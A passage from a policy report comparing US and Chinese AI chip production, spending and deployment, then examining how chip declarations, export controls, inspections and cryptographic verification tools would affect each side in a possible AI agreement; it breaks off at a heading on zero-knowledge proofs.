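3. It divided by 0.63 to include Google, Amazon and other designers, because Nvidia used 63 percent of the capacity for a packaging step that nearly all American AI chips need.

"American" here means designed by American companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the chips. IFP assumed that a quarter of the chips not sold to China would go to American partners.

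The Huawei range combines two conflicting forecasts. The research company SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's output to fall from 146,000 B300-equivalents in 2025 to 62,000, while Bloomberg expected it to rise from 95,000 to 160,000. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources and counted silicon that Huawei already had in storage, according to a copy of its report posted by IEEE ComSoc.

Epoch AI has since made a higher estimate. It expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. The table converts IFP's figures to the same unit.

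| Source of estimate for 2026 | American output, in H100-equivalents | Huawei's output | Huawei as a share of the American figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, using SemiAnalysis for Huawei | 26.1 million, all designers | about 235,000 | 0.9% |
| IFP, using Bloomberg for Huawei | 26.1 million, all designers | about 606,000 | 2.3% |
| Epoch AI | 23 million, Nvidia only | 880,000 | 3.8% |

The estimates are closer than they appear in the last column. If Nvidia accounts for 63 percent of American output, as IFP assumes, Epoch AI's figure implies an American total of about 36.5 million and a Huawei share of 2.4 percent. IFP also adds 50 percent to Huawei's output to account for other Chinese designers, which would bring China's share to about 3.6 percent. Feith and IFP both argue for tight limits on chip sales to China, so they had a reason to stress the gap, but the newer estimate shows a similar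 one.

Huawei's individual chips are also weaker. CFR compared the two companies' published plans and found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's, a gap it expected to grow to 17 times by 2027. Epoch AI reaches similar figures and thinks Huawei will stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. Huawei tries to compensate by connecting thousands of chips into one system, which Epoch AI considers its most competitive area.

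Analysts disagree about what limits Huawei's chip production. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would have enough capacity to make Huawei's processors. Epoch AI blames a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that feed data to a processor. It estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Half will use a slower type, and the rest will depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. American Affairs (2026) is more optimistic about China, arguing that Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment are on the rise and will have a dramatic effect by the end of the decade.

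Annual chip output overstates the gap in what each country can use, because China has also obtained many foreign chips. IFP put the American advantage in AI supercomputing capacity at only about five to one in 2025. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) by the end of that year, about a third of its compute. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, so they have more compute than is inside China.

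### Spending and electricity

The gap in investment is also large. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a US House committee in April that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft had spent about $80 billion in 2025, and Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. These figures compare one Chinese company with the largest American ones, so they do not give the ratio of total US to Chinese investment.

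Chip sales give a rough check. Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Huawei's 2025 figure is about 5 percent of the $155 billion that IFP projected for Nvidia's comparable sales in the financial year that ended in January 2026.

Electricity is China's clearest advantage. Chan reports that China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, and that in four years it added as much as the entire American grid. American data centers may need 426 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of about 49 gigawatts. Most of China's new capacity is solar and wind, which on average produce well below their maximum. But even at a fifth of maximum output, the 2025 additions would supply about 108 gigawatts, more than twice what the American data centers may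 need.

In the United States, data centers have to wait for permits, grid connections and transformers. Feith adds that some of the transformers and other power equipment come from China.

Abundant power helps China use less efficient chips. IFP calculated that Huawei's CloudMatrix system needed about 2.5 times as much electricity as top Nvidia servers for the same amount of computing. But power cannot replace chips that China does not have. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* argues that Americans often overrate China's position by mistaking resources for useful capabilities. Electricity without enough chips seems to be a good example.

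### Deployment

Chan thinks Chinese policymakers care less about building the most powerful model than about using AI throughout the economy. If so, the frontier lag is in something that matters more to Washington than to Beijing.

By some measures China leads this other race. Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and developers have built more new models on Chinese models than on American ones. Airbnb, an American company, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent. China can also use its existing factories and suppliers to build robots. The Chinese company Unitree said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

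But American companies earn much more from their models, and Waymo and Tesla lead in self-driving technology. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because a developer may download a model and never run it, and millions of people may use a closed model that can't be downloaded.

### How Chinese companies and officials describe their position

Chinese companies tend to present themselves as weak in chips but strong in models. Feith notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips their main constraint. Z.ai, meanwhile, claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test.

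Moonshot made more modest claims about how its model, Kimi K3, compares with the best American models. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Companies choose which results to publish, and some evidence suggests that public tests overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models* found that public tests underestimated open models' lag by almost a factor of two compared with private tests.

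Chinese state media stress the country's progress in AI. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap between the two countries' best models at around 3 percent, "the lowest on record". The government admits more weakness in its own plans. Chan reports that the latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American-led export controls, with a particular focus on semiconductors.

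### What outsiders cannot see

Public tests mostly cover models that companies have released or are about to release. They do not show what a company has finished but not released, or how much compute it used for research. Chinese models are often easier for outsiders to examine. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, which a Chinese laboratory cannot do with a closed American model.

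Chip estimates have a similar weakness. When IFP wrote its report, every Huawei AI chip that analysts were known to have taken apart contained a TSMC processor and Korean memory. Forecasts of purely Chinese production therefore depended on models of factory capacity, and estimates of the share of chips that would be usable ranged from 5 to 20 percent.

Military AI is much harder to assess. Chan says only that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for attack and defense. Feith cites a Reuters report that two Chinese universities close to the PLA bought servers with restricted American chips, but the purchases do not show how the universities used the servers. Outsiders would need to know which models each military uses, what data it trains them on, and how well they work when an enemy jams or deceives them.

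The hacking tests are the closest public evidence, but AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders. A lead of several months in public models may also matter little if an armed force takes years to adopt them. A slightly older model that officers have tested and trained with could be more useful than an unfamiliar newer one.

### The weaker side in each field

China trails the United States in frontier models and, by a much larger margin, in compute. If disclosure exposes weakness, China has more reason to hide its chip stocks than its models, many of which its companies already give away. The United States trails China in adding electricity supply, but its shortages are public knowledge, so it could gain little by trying to hide them.

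In deployment, China leads the United States in open-model downloads and the capacity to mass-produce robots but trails it in revenue and self-driving cars. In military AI, the two governments may not know which of them is weaker. Each could then refuse transparency for fear of revealing that it is behind, and neither could use the rule that transparency favors the stronger side to predict whether it would benefit.

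## Would chip and compute declarations help enforce US export controls?

China trails the United States most in compute, and much of its compute came from abroad. If China declared its AI chips under an agreement with the United States, it would be giving a list of them to the government that decides which American chips it may buy. The United States could use the list to check that China was keeping the agreement, and also to enforce its export controls on chips, chipmaking tools and related technology.

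### What China would have to declare

No compute agreement exists yet, so proposals are the best guide to what one would require. One of the most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of AI much smarter than humans. The draft agreement would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above 10^22. To enforce these limits, a coalition led by the United States and China would find existing AI chips, track new ones as factories make them, and check what the chips are used for.

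Such a system would need at least five kinds of information, and the US Commerce Department could use each of them for its own purposes.

| Declared item | Use in an AI agreement | Possible use by Commerce |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts by type | Adding up each side's compute | Finding types it never licensed for China; estimating Huawei's output |
| Serial numbers | Preventing double counting | Tracing a chip to its first buyer, then to a reseller |
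| Data-center sites | Telling inspectors where to go | Identifying owners and putting them on the Entity List of foreign organizations that need a license for American technology |
| Power draw | Checking that chip counts are plausible | Estimating undeclared chips and the efficiency of Chinese ones |
| Large training runs | Checking limits on training | Working out how much compute a company can reach, and tightening a threshold |

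Power draw is sensitive information because analysts can use it to estimate how many chips a site runs. If a site uses 50 megawatts and each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the site can run about 36,000 chips. If the owner declared 25,000, either each chip needs more power than analysts assumed or about 11,000 chips are missing from the declaration.

A similar calculation works for training runs. If a chip like Nvidia's H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^25 operations finished in 60 days needs about 4,800 of them. A company that lawfully owned only 2,000 must have obtained the rest of its compute some other way.

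Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. They also list export controls on AI chips as one way to enforce their agreement, so the same officials might well work on both verification and export controls.

### An accounting example

In a hypothetical example, China declares 1,000,000 AI chips. American records show 700,000 lawful imports, and analysts estimate that Chinese factories supplied 200,000. That leaves 100,000 unexplained.

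Smugglers may have brought in the unexplained chips, but analysts may also have underestimated how many chips Chinese factories produced. If the factories could have supplied anywhere from 100,000 to 300,000 chips, the unexplained number could be anywhere from zero to 200,000. The Commerce Department could hardly act against anyone on the basis of such a wide range.

A declaration by type gives a much clearer picture:

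| Type of chip | Declared | Lawful imports | Estimated domestic supply | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older American chips, legal when sold | 690,000 | 700,000 | 0 | −10,000 |
| Advanced American chips, never licensed for China | 80,000 | 0 | 0 | 80,000 |
| Chinese chips | 230,000 | 0 | 200,000 | 30,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 700,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 |

Uncertainty about Chinese factories now affects only the count of Chinese chips. The 80,000 advanced American chips have no lawful source, regardless of how many chips Huawei produced. Commerce also learns that its estimate of China's domestic supply was about 30,000 chips too low. The 10,000 missing imported chips may have broken down or left the country. In the combined total, this shortfall had partly offset the other two gaps.

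Declarations would help more if they included serial numbers, because manufacturers normally record the serial numbers of the equipment they ship. If 50,000 of the 80,000 chips were traced to a single distributor, Commerce would know to investigate that distributor first.

China could foresee all this and declare only 920,000 chips, leaving out the 80,000. Only 20,000 would then remain unexplained, and analysts could easily attribute those to Huawei. The AI agreement would begin with 8 percent of China's chips outside it. The United States would lose too, because China would have the strongest reason to hide the chips that the United States most wanted to monitor.

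The real uncertainty is much greater. Feith gave the Senate an estimate of smuggled compute whose high end is more than five times its low end. An honest count by type would narrow that range greatly. It could also help China, because a true figure near the low end would weaken the case in Washington for tighter controls.

### The export rules in late 2026

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022 and has changed the rules several times since. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is two generations behind the company's leading chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, implemented the decision in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS used to presume that it would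 deny licenses for these sales, but now reviews each application individually.

The policy covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, according to JD Supra (2026). TPP is Commerce's measure of computing speed, adjusted for the precision of the calculations. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the main conditions:

- Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers for use at home, and may not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
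- Chinese buyers must have compliance procedures, including screening of their own customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.
- Eligible chips that pass through the United States on the way to China face a 25 percent tariff.

Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that BIS still presumes it will refuse licenses for transfers of these chips within China. A declaration that listed H200s by site and owner could therefore expose a violation even if every chip had entered the country lawfully.

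Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips in the quarter ending October 25, but in November it said it had stopped shipping them. Beijing had also been holding up deliveries. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reported that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China.

Those 600,000 chips could easily throw off the accounting. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out, so American records might count the chips as delivered while a declaration of mainland data centers would leave them out. That error would be six times the unexplained number in the example above and could hide real smuggling.

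The newest rule covers chips that Chinese companies use but don't own. Since November 19, 2026, a supplier has needed a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center anywhere in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP of compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned recipients that report to Commerce.

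About 750 H100s or H200s have a combined maximum power of 12 million TPP, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the training speed assumed above, 750 H100s would reach Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 operations in about 39 days. If Chinese companies declared such runs on rented chips, Commerce would learn that the threshold still allowed them, and could lower the threshold.

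China's Ministry of Commerce promised unspecified countermeasures to the new rule, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Smuggling these chips breaks American law, but Beijing does not accept the law as legitimate. It sees an honest declaration as helping a foreign government enforce sanctions against Chinese companies.

### Location checks and the H20 dispute

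Congress wants to know where exported chips are without asking China. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sent abroad to have some means of tracking their location or checking inventories. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defense bill, though it was not yet law.

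The draft Chip Security Act allows several kinds of checks, including inspections, statements from companies and signals from the chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a March version that would give Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement. She criticizes it for allowing periodic inspections, because random ones would be harder to prepare for. She says she has no legal training, but her point about inspections matches the practice of arms control treaties such as the INF Treaty, which provided for short-notice visits.

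A signal-based check can estimate a chip's location by timing its reply. A trusted computer sends a message, the chip answers with a code that proves its identity, and the delay puts an upper limit on the chip's distance. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is no more than about 1,000 kilometers away. The check can often show roughly what region a chip is in, but not which building. That may be enough for export controls, and a military planner would learn little from it.

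The semiconductor industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, an association member, told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that he has nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not comment.

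On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require specialized cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can verify a chip's identity and location for BIS audits. The software covered more than 100,000 chips at the time, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, out of the millions Nvidia has sold.

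Beijing is already suspicious of such features. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with earlier American limits, and Washington banned its export in April 2025, as The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* recounts. In July, Washington said sales could resume. On July 31, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, hidden ways for outsiders to access or control the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and American experts' claims that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no technical evidence of any.

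Lawmakers had introduced the Chip Security Act less than three months earlier. The regulator evidently treated a proposal to locate chips as a sign that Americans might also be able to disable them, though these are different abilities. Nvidia's current tool, for instance, is software that customers install on their servers, with no built-in GPS or remote off switch, according to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*. But the software sends its data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, so a Chinese user would have to trust an American company's description of what the software collects, which is Vaynman's problem of demonstrable control.

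The summons is weaker evidence of what Chinese engineers believed. Beijing also wants its companies to buy domestic processors, and a warning about American chips helps Huawei. Either security concerns or that preference could explain its reluctance to allow imports of the H200. Either way, China would be unlikely to accept an American location feature as the basis of an agreement. Such a feature would also not locate Huawei's chips, the part of China's stock that American sales records do not cover.

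### What each side would learn

American agencies already know a good deal about chip exports. License applications name Chinese buyers and the quantities they want. Exporters now have to keep records of the checks foreign data centers make on who owns or controls their customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). American-owned recipients in the five newly restricted countries must report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

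Most of this information comes from outside China. The US Commerce Department can follow a licensed chip to its approved buyer and ask questions about a data center in Singapore, but it has to rely on intelligence, informants and estimates once an unlicensed chip is inside China. Even its records of lawful trade are incomplete. The department approved 879,000 H200 and comparable AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship, but it was unclear how many were shipped, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026).

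China would receive an American declaration in return, but it would already know much of what the declaration contained, because American chip companies publish their revenue and outside researchers map the largest data centers. China would learn more if the declaration covered chips that the American military and intelligence agencies use, but the US government would probably be least willing to include those.

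China would also have fewer ways to act on what it learned. It has restricted exports of critical minerals in response to American controls, and it supplies some of the transformers that American data centers need. Declared sites and power needs might show China where restricting these exports would hurt most. But American companies get their best chips from Taiwan, so China cannot respond to an American chip count by refusing to license chip exports.

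The claim that transparency favors the stronger side is more convincing for chips than for missiles. The side with poorer satellites had more to learn from missile counts, but the United States may have more to learn from chip declarations, because it is more uncertain about China's stock than China is about America's. It also controls much of the chip supply, so it may have more power to act on what it learns.

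### Whether Washington could promise not to use the data

Several remedies could reduce this advantage. China's government does not appear to have proposed any of them in negotiations, so their appeal to Beijing is an inference.

An agreement could bar the United States from using declared data to enforce export controls. American courts apply a comparable rule to witnesses compelled to testify under immunity. Prosecutors may still charge such a witness, but they must show that their evidence came from an independent source. Similarly, the Commerce Department could penalize a reseller only if it had found the reseller without using the declared data.

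That would be hard to prove when the independent source was a spy or an intercept. It would be even harder to apply to general policy. If Commerce lowered a threshold three months after reading China's declaration, nobody outside the department could show what had prompted the change.

A promise from Commerce also would not bind the rest of the US government. On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the Export Control Reform Act to publish Commerce's licensing data on chip sales to China (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). The data included the names of Chinese buyers and the number of chips each could buy.

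Eastland and Ford reported in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Commerce had approved 272,000 chips for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. Tencent was already on the Pentagon's list of companies it links to the Chinese military, and the Pentagon added the other three in June. A Chinese company could have met Commerce's conditions and still been listed by another department. A treaty with its own implementing law would offer better protection than a departmental promise, but Congress could later repeal the law.

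An amnesty for existing chips would address the 80,000 in the example more directly. China could declare them, the agreement would cover them, and their owners would face no penalty. If the amnesty excluded the people who sold the chips, Commerce could use the serial numbers to find the sellers and cut off future supply. Extending it to sellers would mean forgiving people Washington could otherwise prosecute, at a time when members of both parties want stricter enforcement.

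The Commerce Department's treatment of rented compute would make Chinese companies cautious about declaring it. Its Bureau of Industry and Security had earlier advised that providing computational capacity was not subject to its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In November 2026 the bureau took the position that supplying chips to be rented to Chinese companies had been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Morrison Foerster calls such claims contestable. A company that declared rented compute from 2024, believing the rental was legal, might now be providing evidence against its supplier.

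The same rule gives data centers that already serve Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a license. This grace period falls well short of an amnesty because Commerce can refuse the license. An amnesty that Beijing could rely on would have to cover named types of chips up to a fixed date, include companies that had rented compute in good faith, and be written into law.

China could also declare totals without locations. In the example, Commerce would then learn that 100,000 chips were unexplained but not who had them. If China declared only its total computing power, without a breakdown by chip type, Commerce could not tell smuggled chips from extra Chinese production. This remedy does not depend on an American promise, because Washington would never receive the more useful details.

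Nobody could check a declared total, because inspectors have to visit particular buildings. A government that wanted to hide 80,000 chips could leave them out of its total. Declaring totals might work as a first step, since it would commit both governments to a number they would later have to defend. But totals could not support an agreement under which a few tens of thousands of hidden chips would matter.

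A neutral custodian could hold the full list and tell each government only whether the other was within the limits. Scher and colleagues propose a technical body to coordinate verification, but they also want the United States and China to be able to verify compliance independently, so both governments could still learn the details themselves. A custodian that reported only on the limits would have to stay silent if it found 80,000 chips that had reached China in violation of American law. Congress would probably object, and some of the custodian's American staff might too.

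Because the CIA infiltrated inspection teams in Iraq, Beijing would have reason to doubt that a custodian could keep American intelligence out. Washington would have to believe that the custodian had found everything. Cryptographic methods might reduce how much the custodian needed to see, but the custodian would still depend on governments for money, staff and access, each of which gives them some influence over it.

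The last remedy is to ease the controls in exchange for China's cooperation. Sebastian Mallaby, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks Washington should consider loosening them in return for an AI safety pact, according to Domino Theory. He calls the controls "an act of aggression" and argues that they did not stop China from building powerful AI. If Washington legalized sales of a type of chip to China, China would have less reason to hide new purchases of it, but past purchases would still need an amnesty.

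Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration and is now at the same council, thinks China sees American interest in talks as a chance to win concessions and close the gap. He would pair narrow safety talks with tighter controls. The AI company Anthropic also favors tighter controls, arguing that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release products with less safety testing. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so the controls also serve its commercial interests. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, replies that publicly treating Chinese progress as illicit will make technical safety talks harder.

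Washington could ease export controls in stages. The Commerce Department might license a batch of chips after each verified declaration, and China could stop declaring if the licenses stopped. Neither side would have to trust the other for longer than one stage. But neither could undo a completed stage, since Commerce would keep the information and Chinese companies would keep the chips.

China recently refused most H200s, which suggests that offering it older chips would not secure much cooperation. It might want newer chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, but the AI Overwatch Act would block their sale to China for at least 18 months. Congressional leaders cleared that bill for inclusion in the same defense package as the Chip Security Act. If both become law, the US will have more ways to find chips abroad but less freedom to offer China better ones in exchange for a declaration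 of its chips.

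## What an AI inspection would reveal, and to which side

A list of chips would mostly expose China, but an inspection of the laboratories that use those chips could expose the United States more, because much of the American lead in AI consists of information that others can copy.

Missile inspections carried less of this danger. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate (AMC Insights, 2026). Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Even if an inspector learned how the other side built a missile, the inspector's country still needed a factory, materials and skilled workers to build one.

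A finished AI model is a file consisting mainly of weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. A state that copied the weights of the best American model could use the model once it had enough suitable chips. The main ideas behind a training method might fit on a few pages.

Suppose the leader uses 100 units of compute on experiments to find a good training method and another 20 on the final training run. A follower that learns the method saves the first 100, and one that gets the weights saves all 120. The saving matters more to a country that is short of compute, as China is. But it would not make China equal to the leader, because China would still have fewer chips for running the model and doing the next round of research.

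For secrets like these, openness favors the weaker side, contrary to the Chinese argument. American officials similarly feared in the 1980s that Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and advanced radar.

### What an inspector might learn

To check that a training run stayed below an agreed limit, an inspector might ask about chip inventories, the connections between chips, network traffic and the training work. Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, writes in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that the answers would also show how quickly a state can mobilize compute, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a laboratory organizes its most valuable process. Daley does not compare what each country would lose, so the comparison that follows is inferred from the two countries' positions in models and chips.

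| What an inspector might learn | Examples | Who probably has more to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial secrets | Training code, choice of data, weights | United States |
| Bottlenecks | Chip shortages, breakdowns, spare capacity | China |
| Military uses | Which data centers serve the armed forces or intelligence agencies | Unclear |
| Attack routes | Network layout, security arrangements, power and cooling connections | United States from theft, China from sabotage |

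Chinese companies already publish the weights of many of their best models, so an inspector could take less from them. The leading American companies keep theirs secret, along with most of their methods. Some proposals would bring inspectors very close to those methods. For example, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists reviews of AI training code among 28 possible ways to check a ban on certain research.

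The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would have its technical body pass everything it received or produced, including monitoring data and inspection results, to both Washington and Beijing. They cite the International Atomic Energy Agency's duty to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets" as a precedent for confidentiality. But such a duty would do little to protect an American laboratory's secrets if the Chinese government was entitled to see the inspection results.

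China has more reason than the United States to worry that an inspection would reveal its bottlenecks. A record of idle and broken chips would show the United States where Chinese developers are most vulnerable to tighter export controls, while America's shortage of electricity is already public.

Military uses are harder to judge, because the two governments may not know which of them is ahead, and a single cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative by Harack, Trager and colleagues, rates the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and still "limited" after five years of serious effort.

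Knowing a site's layout and defenses could help an attacker steal a model or shut the site down. Theft would hurt the United States more because its secret models are better, while sabotage might hurt China more because it would struggle to replace the chips.

An inspection could therefore favor either side, depending on where the inspectors went and what they asked.

### Distillation and the value of access

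A developer can copy some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights or code by training another model on its outputs, a method called distillation. In 2026 Americans accused Chinese developers of copying American models this way.

If the accusations are right, even the access an ordinary customer can buy is valuable to a follower. Weights or training code would be more valuable, since a model's answers show what it can do but not how its developer built it. Distillation's contribution to Chinese progress is hard to determine, because Chinese models also depend on their developers' own research and compute. The accusers also either compete with the companies they accuse or want tighter controls on them.

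Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers, also weakens one American objection to inspection. Chinese developers can already question public American models, so an inspector who did the same would reveal little new. A safety test also needs far fewer answers than distillation does. If a useful distillation took 10 million answers, a test with 5,000 questions would supply 0.05 percent of them. Tests of unreleased models would be more sensitive, because a rival has no other way to question those models.

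### Proving compliance without showing the rest

Lawfare has published an optimistic argument that the United States and China could verify an AI treaty without giving up their secrets. Cryptography allows one party to run an agreed program on its private data and prove to the other that the result is correct, without showing the data.

Arms control specialists have tried something similar with nuclear warheads. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes physical checks that confirm a warhead is genuine while keeping its design secret. The checks often need specialized hardware and rely on a limited set of measurements taken once. A data center does new work every day, so a single check would not be enough.

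Daley proposes a standard for such systems that he calls "filterability". A filterable system separates proof of compliance from all other information and lets the inspected state check what the other side collected, kept and disclosed. This extends Vaynman's idea of demonstrable control from a single tool to a whole agreement. Four techniques could help meet the standard.

#### Tamper-evident logs

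A log of this kind uses hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes its hash. As it works, the data center gives the verifier hashes of its records but keeps the records themselves. If the verifier later asks for a record, it can use the hash to check whether anyone has altered that record.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of a log's entries in pairs until only one hash is left. The operator can reveal one entry and prove that it belongs to the log without revealing the others. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 hashes.

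*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes logging all data that enters and leaves an AI cluster. The verifier would hold hashes of this data and have samples checked in a facility designed to protect their contents. The hashes would reveal almost nothing about the data, but a log can still show when a cluster was busy and roughly how much it communicated.

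This is still a proposed design, but some simpler checks are closer to use. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which summarizes a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers that May, suggests that current methods could prove which version of a model is running.

#### Re-running samples

A log can prove that nobody changed a record afterward, but not that the record was true to begin with. The verifier can test this by repeating part of the declared work and comparing the results. Suppose a developer divides a training run into 1,000 segments, and 50 of them do not match what it declared. A verifier that re-runs 60 randomly chosen segments has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one mismatch while repeating only 6 percent of the run.

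In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) combine occasional re-runs with quick "fingerprints" of how a model behaves during training. They tested the method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights and report little extra work for the developer. Frontier models are far larger, and the method was designed for scientific claims, where a false result does less harm than a broken treaty.

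Re-running a developer's work to check it puts the leader's most valuable secrets at risk, because the inspector needs the code, the data and a copy of the partly trained model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore discuss doing this in a data center that all parties trust not to leak, which they call "a tall order".

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper, proposes a design meant to avoid relying on any one trusted chip. Several different machines would repeat the same calculation to check each other's results. The operators would disconnect the facility from outside networks and wipe its memory to prevent leaks.

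#### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that runs approved code on encrypted data and hides the contents even from the computer's owner. The hardware also produces an attestation, a signed statement of which code it is running.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used an enclave in 2026 to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unused questions from a safety benchmark. After both sides approved the code, the encrypted questions and the model's weights went into the enclave. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the test kept the weights and the questions confidential, and only AVERI could decrypt the results. This shows the method works between willing partners. But the enclave belonged to Google, and a rival government would want much stronger evidence that the owner could not interfere.

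An enclave can also limit how much an auditor learns. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a system in which an AI auditor inside the enclave reads the private files and answers true-or-false questions about them. A cap on questions limits the leakage to about 80 bits a session, one bit for each answer.

A model with a trillion weights, stored at eight bits each, contains 8 trillion bits. If an auditor can learn 80 bits per session, extracting the model would take 100 billion sessions. But 29 bits are enough to identify any square kilometer on Earth, and 10 bits can give a chip count to the nearest thousand, up to a million. One session could therefore reveal the locations of two secret sites and the size of a chip stock, which together take 68 bits.

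A cap on the amount of information thus protects American weights much better than it protects Chinese locations and shortages. Training methods fall in between. A complete recipe is long, but a single bit can confirm that a technique works, which might save a follower months of experiments.

Similar protection could go next to the AI chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that a developer could use such hardware to prove that a training run met certain requirements without revealing the run's size or exact test results. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

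Cloud companies already sell enclaves to customers who want to protect their data. A treaty would need enclaves that could withstand attacks by a state with physical access to the machine. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the gap substantial but narrowing.

#### Zero-knowledge proofs

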